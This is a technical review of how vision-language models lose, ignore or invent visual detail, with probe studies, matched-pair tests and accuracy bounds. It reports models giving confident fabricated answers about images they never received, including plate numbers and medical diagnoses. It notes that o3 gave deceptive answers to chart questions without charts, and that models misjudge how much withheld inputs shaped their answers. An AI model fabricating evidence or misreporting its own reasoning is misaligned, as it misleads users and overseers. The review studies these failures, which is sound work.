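Invented names are harder to notice because they barely change the error rate. On a page of 2,000 characters, replacing a ten-letter name with another of the same length adds at most half a percentage point. Gardella and colleagues found that models added people to lists of names and replaced some people and countries with others. A single false name could matter more than hundreds of misspellings because the archive supports investigations of human rights abuses.

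Where the researchers could choose the prompt, they told the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Even so, most of the models they compared wrote plausible words for one region that had no recoverable text. The words differed between models, which suggests they came from patterns the models had learned and not from the page.

Most of the replaced names, however, were clearly legible in the images. Those errors resemble the corrected spellings in DeepSeek-OCR, and more pixels might not prevent them. Gardella and colleagues give examples but no counts, so how often these errors occur is unknown from their study.

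### Answers when there is no image

The extreme case is a question about an image that the model never received. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, including "What is the license plate number shown?" They sent each question without an image and without mentioning that one was missing. GPT-5 judged the responses. A response counted as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

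The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

The invented details could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide.

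These questions encourage a mirage because their wording assumes that an image exists. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed scans and skin photos that didn't exist, and named diseases more often than it called the result normal. But the researchers told Gemini that there was one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to a neutral question. Asadi and colleagues also found that chat apps acknowledged missing images more often than developer interfaces did, although mentioning an attachment seemed to remove this advantage.

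Whether a model refuses to answer can also depend on the type of question. When *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked models questions without an image, Gemma 4 explicitly refused 293 of 300 about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counts, perhaps because a small number is always a plausible answer to a counting question. Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-2 never explicitly refused.

A model can also answer correctly without an image. The four models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy across six benchmarks when they were given no images. Some of this is luck, since one of the benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions and random guessing would get about half of them right.

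In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. The questions and answer options must have contained strong clues, so luck was not the whole explanation.

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell in most categories. They infer that a model acting as if an image were present can use patterns in a benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing openly.

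Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that some mirages arise when the model answers from the text alone, and others when it forms an internal representation of a false image. They trained probes to recognise responses that stayed nearly the same with and without the image. On radiology questions, probes on the language model's internal values were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier that used only the words of the response.

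This shows that the internal values contain some information about mirages beyond the wording, but not that false images exist inside the model. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose the false images as a hypothesis, based on differences between benchmarks. Probes on the vision encoder found no signal.

Their most accurate probes, which reached about 97%, used the difference between the model's internal values with and without the image. The researchers also used the model's response without the image to decide which cases counted as mirages, so these probes may have partly detected whether that response mentioned that the image was missing.

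### Getting models to abstain

Telling a model that it may abstain often doesn't work. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) told two open models to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never did, although on the few occasions it abstained, its answer would always have been wrong. Other models abstain more often but at the wrong times. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), no model scored above 55% on both precision and recall when identifying spatial questions that were unanswerable because the view was blocked.

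Changing how a model chooses its words gives inconsistent results. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested two methods, M3ID and VCD, that used a second pass without the image to reduce the influence of language. M3ID lowered the error rates of two Qwen models by 1 to 2 percentage points in Greek but raised them by 3 to 8 points in Arabic. VCD helped these models in Arabic and had no significant effect in Greek.

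Training has a larger effect. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting this. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, GPT-5 with reasoning gave deceptive responses 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor o3. However, the test closely resembled the training, and GPT-5 still produced mirages in the study by Asadi and colleagues. The two studies used different questions and definitions of failure, so their rates can't be compared directly.

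He and colleagues likewise rewarded their model for reproducing readable characters and leaving the others blank. The model scored 44 on unclear characters when the reward covered only clear ones, and 61 when it also covered unclear characters and the final text. The model's scores on ordinary text-reading tests hardly changed.

Yao and colleagues tried to detect likely errors without changing the model. They trained small probes on the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the language model computes at each layer, to predict whether an answer was correct. They then combined the votes of the probes from the five best-performing layers to decide whether to abstain. The table shows how often each method correctly chose to answer when the answer was right or abstain when it was wrong, averaged over four sets of questions about text in images and videos.

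| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 42.7% | 50.4% |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Agreement among five answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Second model trained to judge answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Vote among hidden-state probes | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The probes beat the best alternative for each model, but only by 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. They did worse on unfamiliar data. Probes trained on Qwen's answers about charts, maps and web pages were right 76% of the time on similar questions but only 54% on the other three sets. Training on a more varied set raised the average on unfamiliar data to 67%.

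Yao and colleagues also tested the probes on conditions absent from their training, including text covered by white boxes and images with added noise. The probes averaged 82.5% accuracy, which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that they detect uncertainty in general. But a model will get most questions about covered text wrong, so a probe could score well on those images just by abstaining most of the time.

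Artificial edits can mislead researchers in another way. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A probe could identify the unanswerable cases more than 99% of the time using the image but not the question, so it may only have learned to spot blank cells.

Even a reliable error probe wouldn't show why an answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues trained theirs only on whether answers were correct, so a warning could mean that the detail never arrived or that the model misread it. A probe also needs access to the model's internal values, which online services don't normally provide, so their users have to rely on the reply itself. In Vohra and Xu's lost-detail cases, Claude replied that it couldn't tell or gave a confidence below 70 at least 91% of the time, compared with 52% to 57% for Gemini.

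## Controls that show a reported detail was absent

For some images, a matched-pair test can show whether a tiny detail reached the model that reported it. The tester makes two images that differ only in that detail, such as a 2 in one and a 5 in the other, and runs both through the model's preprocessing. If the results are identical, the model can't have read the digit in either image.

### The matched-pair test

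1. Make two source images for which the same question has different correct answers. Keep everything except the detail the same, so that the surroundings can't give the answer away.
2. Run both images through the model's own preprocessing and save the results. With an open model this gives the exact seen image, and Ge and colleagues rebuilt seen images bit for bit in this way.
3. Compare everything that depends on the image, including any thumbnail. If it all matches, the detail is absent from the seen image.
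4. If the seen images differ, run the encoder and compare its outputs, then compare the visual tokens.
5. Ask the question about each image separately, over many pairs, and count the correct answers.

An encoder rarely produces identical outputs for two images that differ when they reach it. *ResVision* (2026) found that the encoder of a recent Qwen model made fine patterns weaker and harder to tell apart, which is a partial loss. Discarding the tokens that cover a detail doesn't guarantee its absence either, because attention inside the encoder may already have copied traces of it into other tokens.

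### Why accuracy cannot exceed 50%

Suppose the two seen images are identical and the model answers "2" with probability $p$ and "5" with probability $1-p$. It receives the same input both times, so $p$ is the same for both images. The model is right with probability $p$ on the image with the 2 and $1-p$ on the image with the 5, and its average accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\big[p+(1-p)\big]=\tfrac12.$$

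Accuracy is lower if the model sometimes abstains or names another digit. Longer reasoning, a second pass over the same tokens or a vote among many answers can't help, because they all start from the same input. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves this and extends it to mixed collections. If a share $\kappa$ of the pairs is identical after preprocessing, accuracy can't exceed $1-\kappa/2$, even for a model that answers all the remaining pairs correctly.

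They also give a bound for inputs that differ. Let $\mu_2$ and $\mu_5$ be the distributions of the model's input for images with a 2 and with a 5. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. A reader that answers "2" for every input in a set $A$, and "5" otherwise, has accuracy

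$$\tfrac12\big[\mu_2(A)+1-\mu_5(A)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[\mu_2(A)-\mu_5(A)\big]\le\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

A reader that answers partly at random is a mixture of such readers, so it can't do better.

This bound is of limited use for a single pair of images. Preprocessing normally gives the same result every time, so each distribution consists of one preprocessed image. TV is then 0 if the two preprocessed images are identical and 1 if they differ at all, because a perfect reader could tell them apart even by one brightness level in one pixel. TV falls between 0 and 1 only when something varies at random from photo to photo, such as camera noise.

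### A worked example

This example is illustrative. The pixel arithmetic is exact for plain averaging, but the model's answers are invented. Each digit is 3 pixels wide and 5 tall, in black on white:

```
 2      5
###    ###
..#    #..
###    ###
#..    ..#
###    ###
```

Both digits have 11 black pixels. Shrinking the image by a factor of 5 per side averages each block of 25 pixels into one. If the digit falls inside a single block, the resulting pixel is 44% black for either digit, so the model receives identical images.

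The seen images can also match when the digit falls across several blocks. The digits differ only at the ends of their second and fourth rows, and these differences cancel unless the grid separates those two rows and also the left column from the right. The seen images therefore differ in only 4 of the 25 positions a digit can have relative to the grid. For pairs placed evenly over all 25 positions, $\kappa$ is 21/25, so no model could score above 58%.

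Suppose a tester makes 200 pairs using only the 21 positions that give identical seen images, and the model answers at random, giving "5" 70% of the time. By chance alone, its two answers will differ in $2\times0.7\times0.3=42\%$ of the pairs, or about 84. The number of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of what detail reaches the model, and the tester has to check whether the answers change in the right direction.

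Let $R$ be the number of pairs with both answers right and $W$ the number with both wrong. In every other pair the model gives the same answer twice, so exactly one answer is right. For $N$ pairs, accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\frac{R-W}{2N}.$$

If 86 answers change, 45 in the right direction and 41 in the wrong one, accuracy is 51%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 56%, which is consistent with the guaranteed 50%. A result far above 50% would suggest a mistake in the test, such as a file name that contains the digit.

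*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) likewise reports both the share of pairs with changed answers and the share with both answers right. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the share with both right. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer scores zero on this measure, because it answers both images in a pair the same way. A model that ignores the image but samples its answers can get both right by luck, and in the example above it would do so in 21% of the pairs.

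### Why identical pairs are rare

The 2 and the 5 are an unusually convenient pair. In the same typeface, a 3 has 11 black pixels and an 8 has 13. Averaging preserves the total amount of black, so the images the model sees for the 3 and the 8 must differ somewhere. If the digit falls inside one block, the averaged pixel differs by about 20 brightness levels between the two images.

Rounding can hide a fainter difference. In the drone photo, each new pixel averages about 13 source pixels, so changing one source pixel by 5 levels moves the average by 0.38 levels. Rounding to whole levels would erase that change about 62% of the time, but it wouldn't erase a black stroke on white paper.

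Cakiroglu and colleagues found a way to make clearly visible differences between images disappear in real preprocessing software. When bicubic resizing halves an image, adding 1, −3, 3 and −1 brightness levels to four neighbouring columns does not change the resized image, because the weighted sums are exactly zero. Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes it visible before resizing. They used this pattern to draw two bands in one image and three in the other, then asked questions whose answers depended on the number of bands.

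All 45 image pairs built for three models were identical after preprocessing. The models' answer scores were also exactly equal within each of the 18 pairs where the scores could be measured. None of the 147 negative controls, such as similar patterns that don't cancel, produced identical images.

The method works only at some ratios between the old and new sizes. With bicubic resizing to a third of the size, the largest number in the pattern is 13. At a ratio of 3.01 it is at least 735, far more than the 255 levels available. The drone photo's ratio of 3.62 is just as unsuitable. At their original sizes, none of 200 benchmark images would be shrunk by a whole-number ratio in preprocessing. Even after Cakiroglu and colleagues resized the images to fit, only 48 yielded identical pairs at the contrast they used, and the marks were clearly legible in 8. Resaving an image as a JPEG can also stop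 the pair from matching.

A natural photo therefore usually needs a weaker claim. A detail is "absent in practice" if the variation between photos leaves even the best possible reader barely above chance. Suppose the two versions differ by 1 brightness level in one pixel, and camera noise has a standard deviation of 3 levels. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best possible reader is right 57% of the time. But if 100 pixels each differ by 1 level, with independent noise, a reader that combines them could be right 95% of the time.

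A model's low accuracy isn't enough to show that a detail was absent. Cakiroglu and colleagues also tested image pairs that preprocessing didn't shrink, so the input images differed, but accuracy was still between 49.75% and 50.28%. Similarly, on the samples in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* to which Qwen3-VL hardly reacted, the six models' encoders registered the blurring, but the models' top answers changed only 2% to 11% of the time.

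### Companion controls

A matched pair shows whether the model could have used the detail. Other controls help explain why it answered as it did.

| Control | What the tester sends | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged detail | the same pair with digits large enough to survive shrinking | the model can't do the task or misunderstood the question |
| Sham change | a pair in which an equally small mark changes elsewhere | any small change to the image can alter the answer |
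| Blank image | the same question with a plain grey image | the wording or the answer options explain correct answers |
| Caption only | the same question with a description of the surroundings in place of the image | the surroundings explain correct answers |

A low score on the tiny digits is evidence of loss from shrinking only if the model can distinguish a 2 from a 5 in the enlarged version. The sham, which changes an irrelevant mark instead of the digit, matters most when the images the model receives differ slightly, because a nearly undecided model may change its answer after any disturbance. If changing the mark alters the answer as often as changing the digit does, the changed answers are not evidence that the model read the digit.

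In balanced pairs, the wording and surroundings can't raise accuracy above 50%, so the blank image and the caption mainly help show where a confident answer comes from. If the model also answers "5" 70% of the time for a blank image, the preference probably comes from the question or from training. On ordinary benchmarks, interpreting the accuracy also requires these two controls. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that kept answering "hay" to a question about what some cows were eating as the image became blurrier. The reference answer was grain, so the model was relying on a familiar association.

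The score without an image needs a correction for guessing. Suppose a model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the images and 51% without them. It appears to keep 85% of its accuracy, but guessing alone would give 50%. Ye and colleagues subtract the chance level $c$ from both scores:

$$\rho=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}.$$

In this case the model keeps only 10% of its advantage over guessing. Correcting for guessing separates benchmarks that otherwise look alike. Without images, a small Qwen model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, but it kept 27% and 66% of its advantage over guessing.

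Careful test design can remove almost all correct answers that a model gives without seeing the image. Ye and colleagues drew pairs of charts in which one labelled point moved. In one pair, the lowest point is at (−1, −1) in one chart and (6, −1) in the other, and the question asks for its horizontal coordinate. After training on such charts, a model found the right point and read its coordinate 87.5% of the time on new, denser charts. When grey images replaced the charts, its accuracy was zero. The researchers also required that the question be unanswerable from captions written without knowledge of it, because a caption written from the source image could mention the detail that shrinking removes.

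### What is possible with hosted models

With a hosted model, the tester can't inspect the pixels the model receives and can usually work out at most the image's size, using the rules that Vohra and Xu checked. The resizing filter also matters, because two images that become identical under one filter may still differ under another. For example, Cakiroglu and colleagues' bicubic pattern doesn't cancel under Lanczos resizing, another common method.

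A tester can get around this by using known software to shrink both images to a size that the service doesn't resize. If the shrunken images are identical, the detail is absent, and the tester can send the same file twice. The model's answers then show what it reports without the detail, but they don't test the service's own resizing.

To test that, the tester has to send the original pairs and rely on the answers. Sending the same image more than once gives a baseline for how often answers change when the image does not. When Vohra and Xu sent a tenth of their eye-exam images a second time, the model read the same code in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and setting, so up to 16% of the answers changed.

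Detecting a weaker trace of the detail takes more pairs. If 40% of the answers change, about 150 pairs are enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points, but about 3,800 are needed to get within 1 point. Even then, a score near 50% shows only that this model extracted little from the detail. A higher score on an enlarged version would make loss in resizing a more likely explanation, but wouldn't prove it.

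### Explanations of a detail that isn't there

Matched pairs can also test the methods researchers use to explain a model's answers. If two seen images are identical, any heat map computed from the model in a repeatable way is identical too, so it can't explain why the correct answer is "2" for one and "5" for the other. The heat map may still highlight the grey pixel where the digit was, and that pixel may have influenced the answer, but treating the highlight as evidence that the model read a 5 is a false positive.

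*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential test of this kind. Saliency maps are heat maps that mark the pixels most important to a model's output. The researchers compared maps from a trained image classifier with maps from the same network after they replaced its learned weights with random ones. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that the images and labels had no real relation. A method that produces nearly the same map in each case can't be showing what the model learned.

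Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each pixel, passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the calculation, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. They looked convincing largely because people often expect a model to use an object's edges.

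Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of these failures came from the choice of images. In a picture of only a handwritten digit, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to the digit, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of an untrained network.

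Testing whether an importance map changes when the model's weights are randomised also has problems. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise easily passes, because it resembles no other map. They also point out that randomising only the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers ignore part of the image, a faithful map should give that part almost no importance both before and after the randomisation.

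An identical pair avoids both difficulties, because the tester knows that the distinguishing detail is missing and the trained model remains unchanged. It also leaves no information about the difference for a probe to find, whereas a network with random weights may preserve some. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews with better-than-chance accuracy from a random language network. The network had learned nothing, but its internal values still depended on the words in the reviews.

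Cakiroglu and colleagues confirmed this with a probe that scored 0.9999 when the fact survived preprocessing and exactly 0.5 on identical pairs. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. If a probe beats chance on such pairs, the tester should look for a leak, such as backgrounds that differ between the two classes.

Researchers can run a similar check when they alter a model's internal values to see how its answer changes. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), a change meant to carry spatial information from the image had an average effect of about +0.16 on two models. With a blank image, the effect stayed within 0.04 of zero. This suggests that the effect depended on the picture's content, although the control used few samples.

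Explanations can also credit evidence that a model never received. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, hid up to four medical tests from a model that predicted Alzheimer's disease and filled the gaps in five ways. The explanation method gave the hidden tests 12% to 23% of the credit for the predictions, and 28% to 45% when all four were missing. Some of this credit is accurate, because the substitute values did influence the predictions. But the more credit the hidden tests received, the more often language models cited them as evidence when writing up the explanations.

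A model's own account of its evidence needs the same kind of check. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, withheld one of two inputs, such as a film's poster or its plot summary, and asked ten models whether restoring it would change their answers. Restoring the input typically changed 70% of the answers about film genres, but the models predicted a change less than 10% of the time. The prompt included a hint that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that hint for two models raised the predicted rate of change for film genres from 10% to 32%, still well below the usual actual rate.

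## What probes recover from vision encoders

When two seen images differ, the encoder may keep the difference or drop it, and researchers usually use probes to find out which.

### How to build a probe

1. Make or collect images with a known value for the detail, such as the number of times two lines cross.
2. Run them through the vision encoder and save its features. The encoder's weights stay frozen, so training the probe can't improve them.
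3. Train a small classifier to predict the value from the features.
4. Test the classifier on new images, and compare its accuracy with guessing.
5. Ask the full model the same question about the same images.

The simplest classifier is linear. Given a list of features $h$ and $C$ possible values, it computes a score for each value and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s_c=w_c\cdot h+b_c,\qquad P(c\mid h)=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{s_k}}.$$

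Training adjusts the weights $w_c$ and constants $b_c$ to give the correct values high probabilities. A linear probe can only multiply features by fixed weights and add them up, so high accuracy means the detail was already in a form that needs little further processing.

An encoder produces one list of features per patch, and researchers have to choose how to feed these lists to a probe. Averaging them over all patches suits a question about the whole image, such as whether two circles overlap. To find out what is at each place, researchers can apply the same probe to each patch separately. They can also join all the lists end to end, which keeps every feature but can give the probe millions of numbers as input.

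If the probe does far better than the full model, the detail is encoded but unused. If the probe does no better than guessing, the encoder may have lost the detail, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

### Lines and circles

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested models on seven tasks with simple shapes. Four leading commercial models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing. In one task, two bent lines cross zero, one or two times. In another, two filled circles of equal size overlap, touch or have a gap between them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

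| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings | 33.3 | 41.6 | 66.9 | 43.4 | 75.4 |
| Do the circles overlap or touch? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 90.8 |

Accuracy fell as the shapes came closer together but hardly differed between images about 400 and 1,150 pixels wide, so a lack of pixels is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors. The models also seem to have understood what to do. In a related task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted overlapping circles correctly 66% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 100% when the researchers moved the circles apart.

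Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed two small open models, one with a CLIP encoder and one with a SigLIP encoder. They averaged the features over all patches and trained a linear classifier on 4,410 line images and 8,880 circle images. They then repeated this with features taken after the connector.

| Encoder and task | Probe before connector | Probe after connector | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
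| CLIP, crossings | 99.5% | 99.6% | 33.1% |
| CLIP, circles | 99.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP, crossings | 100% | 100% | 37.8% |
| SigLIP, circles | 100% | 100% | 83.6% |

The probes made at most five mistakes on 945 test images of lines, while one of the full models did no better than guessing. The connector also lost almost no information, so the language model received what it needed. The full models were tested on the benchmark and the probes on newly generated images, so the tasks were the same but the images may have differed.

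A result from another of the seven tasks also points to the language model. The smallest and largest versions of LLaVA-OneVision use the same SigLIP encoder, but the largest was much better at identifying which letter of a word had a red circle around it.

A low probe score can also come from unsuitable training images. Probes trained on circles that barely overlapped or barely missed each other were perfect on the easier cases too. Probes trained on the easier cases did poorly on close circles, although the features contained the necessary information.

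Small models still do poorly on these tasks. Wizwand's leaderboard *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* lists scores from April 2026 of 61.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.4 for InternVL3.5-8B and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano. All three are below the 77.8 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged in 2024. On a different set of basic visual tasks, *BabyVision* (2026) reports 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, and 94.1% for people.

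Neither result shows how well the largest current models handle lines and circles. They may do much better than the models that failed in 2024, since GPT-6.1 found all 324 symbols on a plain canvas in the tests by Shi and colleagues.

### Dense grids

A grid of coloured cells contains many more details than a pair of circles, and the model has to report them all. In Grid2Matrix, Zhang and colleagues compared probes on the encoder with the full model's transcription of the grid. Their probe, a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, reads the features at each cell's position separately. They trained it on 8,000 images and tested it on 10,000.

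The table gives the percentage of cells with the correct colour when there are three colours. Guessing would give 33%.

| Grid | Qwen3-VL-8B, answers | Qwen3-VL-8B, probe | InternVL3.5-8B, answers | InternVL3.5-8B, probe | Gemini 3 Pro, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 69.6 | – | 97.9 | – | 100 |
| 9 × 9 | 40.0 | – | 65.1 | – | 100 |
| 12 × 12 | 34.6 | – | 35.7 | – | 100 |
| 20 × 20 | – | 99.9 | – | 100 | 84.3 |
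| 32 × 32 | – | 100 | – | 100 | 35.0 |

Qwen3-VL's answers were close to guessing on a grid of 144 cells, but the probe on its encoder was almost perfect with 400 cells and made no errors with 1,024. The gap would probably be at least as large if both had transcribed the same grids, since the larger cells of a 144-cell grid should be easier for the probe.

The full model has a harder task than the probe, which classifies each cell separately. The model must write out 144 numbers in the right order and can lose track of which cell comes next. The errors of both open models fit this explanation, because they become more common towards the right and further down the grid, although accuracy recovers somewhat in the last rows.

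Changing the number of colours gives stronger evidence. Increasing it from three to ten raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on 6 by 6 grids from 70% to 82%, even though guessing became harder. The same change lowered the accuracy of its probe on 48 by 48 grids from 72% to 54%. If the encoder were the main limit on small grids, we'd expect extra colours to hurt the answers too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied colours help the language model keep track of its position in the grid, because fewer patches look alike.

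The size of the language model also matters. Qwen3-VL-32B uses the same type of encoder as the 8B version, but its accuracy on 12 by 12 grids was 62%, compared with 35% for the 8B. The 38B version of InternVL3.5 has a much larger encoder than the 14B version, and the probe did slightly better on it, but the model's accuracy on 12 by 12 grids fell from 46% to 40%.

Gemini 3 Pro transcribed every 12 by 12 grid perfectly, so not all vision-language models fail at this size. Its 35% at 32 by 32 is harder to interpret because the testing procedure limited answers to 2,048 tokens, or two per cell. GPT-5-mini scored 0% at that size, well below guessing, which suggests that it didn't return a usable grid.

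Unusually long answers can't explain every failure. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 transcribe 15-by-15 grids of filled and empty cells. The model did far better when text symbols marked the cells than when the filled cells were plain squares, although the answer had the same number of entries in both cases.

With plain squares, Claude got 65% to 67% of the cells right. The reported precision and recall imply that about 27% of the cells were filled, so answering "empty" every time would have scored 73%. Outside researchers can't probe Claude's encoder, so these results don't show where the information about the squares was lost.

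At 64 by 64, even the probes often fail for these two models, as the earlier results showed. Encoders of a different size from the same families did only slightly better, at 57% for Qwen3-VL and 73% for InternVL3.5. Much of the detail is either gone or no longer in a form this probe can use. The probes' weak spots stay at the same positions in the image whatever the grid size or number of colours. Some also appear in the original SigLIP2 encoder, before its training as part of Qwen3-VL.

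### Counts

Pang and colleagues trained a very small vision-language model to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards, which have 19 by 19 positions. The number of white stones varied independently enough that the model couldn't work out the answer from the total area covered by stones. The model learned to count characters in text up to 99 but saw at most 49 black stones during training.

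Its visual counts were always correct within that range and never correct from 50 stones upwards, although it still counted up to 99 characters in text perfectly.

The probe looks at one patch at a time and decides whether it contains a black stone. If $f(z_i)$ is 1 when the probe detects a stone in the features $z_i$ of patch $i$ and 0 otherwise, the "hidden number" is

$$N_H=\sum_{i=1}^{361}f(z_i).$$

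Pang and colleagues compare it with the true count $N_G$ and the model's answer $N_P$:

$$\text{vision gap}=|N_H-N_G|,\qquad \text{language gap}=|N_H-N_P|.$$

The model's error, $|N_P-N_G|$, is at most the sum of the vision gap and the language gap. If the probe finds all 75 stones on a board and the model answers 49, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26. Many wrong answers were exactly 49, the largest number of stones in training. Others were empty or small numbers such as 5 or 6.

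The researchers trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 stones and tested it on boards with up to 120. The vision gap stayed practically zero throughout, while the language gap jumped at 50 stones.

The probe can go beyond its training range because it never has to handle a large number. A patch with a stone looks much the same on a full board as on an emptier one, and the addition happens outside the model. The result therefore shows that the encoder preserves information about every stone, but not that it computes the total.

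Two further tests show that the language model uses these features. When Pang and colleagues hid the patches of up to three stones from the model, its answer fell by exactly the number hidden almost every time. With five stones hidden, this happened in about three quarters of cases. They also asked the model whether a board had as many black stones as a text had characters. Its accuracy was above 70% for much of the range from 50 to 99 stones and fell to chance (50%) above 100.

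They conclude that the model represents visual and textual numbers separately, partly because the attention heads it needed for the two kinds of counting didn't overlap in 74% of examples. This is weak evidence, since the language part of the small model has only four heads. If each kind of counting depended on one head picked at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time.

The same method gave similar results on Qwen3-VL-32B, a full-size model. The boards had 6 by 6 positions and up to 20 black stones. The average vision gap was below 0.1, but the language gap grew quickly above 4 stones, and by 15 stones the model's counts were almost never right. Probes detected the stones with more than 99% accuracy in the language model's first 40 layers and slightly lower accuracy in the last 20.

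The stones were the ideal size for counting because each one filled a patch of 14 by 14 pixels in the small model. In Qwen3-VL, each was 32 pixels wide, exactly the size of a visual token. Real objects overlap, vary in appearance and cross patch borders, so an encoder could lose some of them before counting begins.

### Positions in charts

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, looked at exact positions. They drew scatter plots with 1 to 16 points on an 8-by-8 grid and gave every point in a plot its own combination of colour and shape. They tested the open models Llama 3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B.

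When asked to list the coordinates of every point, Llama was right about 91% of the time on the simplest plots and 20% on the most crowded. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from a high of 60% to 20%, while InternVL3 stayed nearly perfect.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each of the 16 colour and shape combinations. Each probe received the features of all patches joined end to end, about 2 million numbers for Llama, and predicted the point's two coordinates. They used 1,200 plots for training and 400 for testing. The test plots used coordinate combinations that did not appear in training, so a probe couldn't succeed just by memorising 64 positions.

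The probes were 100% accurate on the encoders of all three models, including the two that listed coordinates badly. On the language model's layers, the results differed:

| Model | Lists coordinates well? | Probe on encoder | Probe on language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | only on simple plots | 100% | improves through the layers but never reaches the encoder's level |
| LLaVA-OneVision | no | 100% | drops sharply and doesn't recover |
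| InternVL3 | yes | 100% | stays fairly high |

Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how information passes from the encoder to the language model. In support of this, giving Llama and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates improved their answers to most other questions about the plots. For example, a model that misreads two positions can't correctly calculate the distance between them, even if its arithmetic is sound.

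The probes don't show exactly where the hand-off fails. In the language model, they used only the question tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the visual tokens pass through the same layers and could still have held the coordinates. A low score may mean that the information hadn't moved from the visual tokens to the text tokens, rather than that the language model had lost it.

Information about each point's position spreads beyond the patch where the point was drawn as it moves through the encoder. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the features of the patches containing points between two plots. Swapping them at the encoder's first layer always changed the model's answer to match the other plot. Swapping them at deeper layers worked less often, because the information had already spread to other patches.

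More recent models do well on these plots. GPT-5 gave the right position for every point it was asked about, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99.6% of the time. Training Llama, an older model, on 100,000 chart questions raised its accuracy on positions from 64% to 92%. The training changed both the encoder and the language model, so the gain doesn't show which of them improved.

### Changes that leave the answer the same

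The studies so far ask whether a particular detail is in the features. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* instead asks whether the encoder registers a change that the answer ignores. The method blurs the part of an image that matters for the question and measures how far the probabilities for the first token of the answer move. If $P$ is the distribution with the clean image and $P'$ the one with the blurred image, the measure is

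$$\text{VSI}=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{P'(a)},$$

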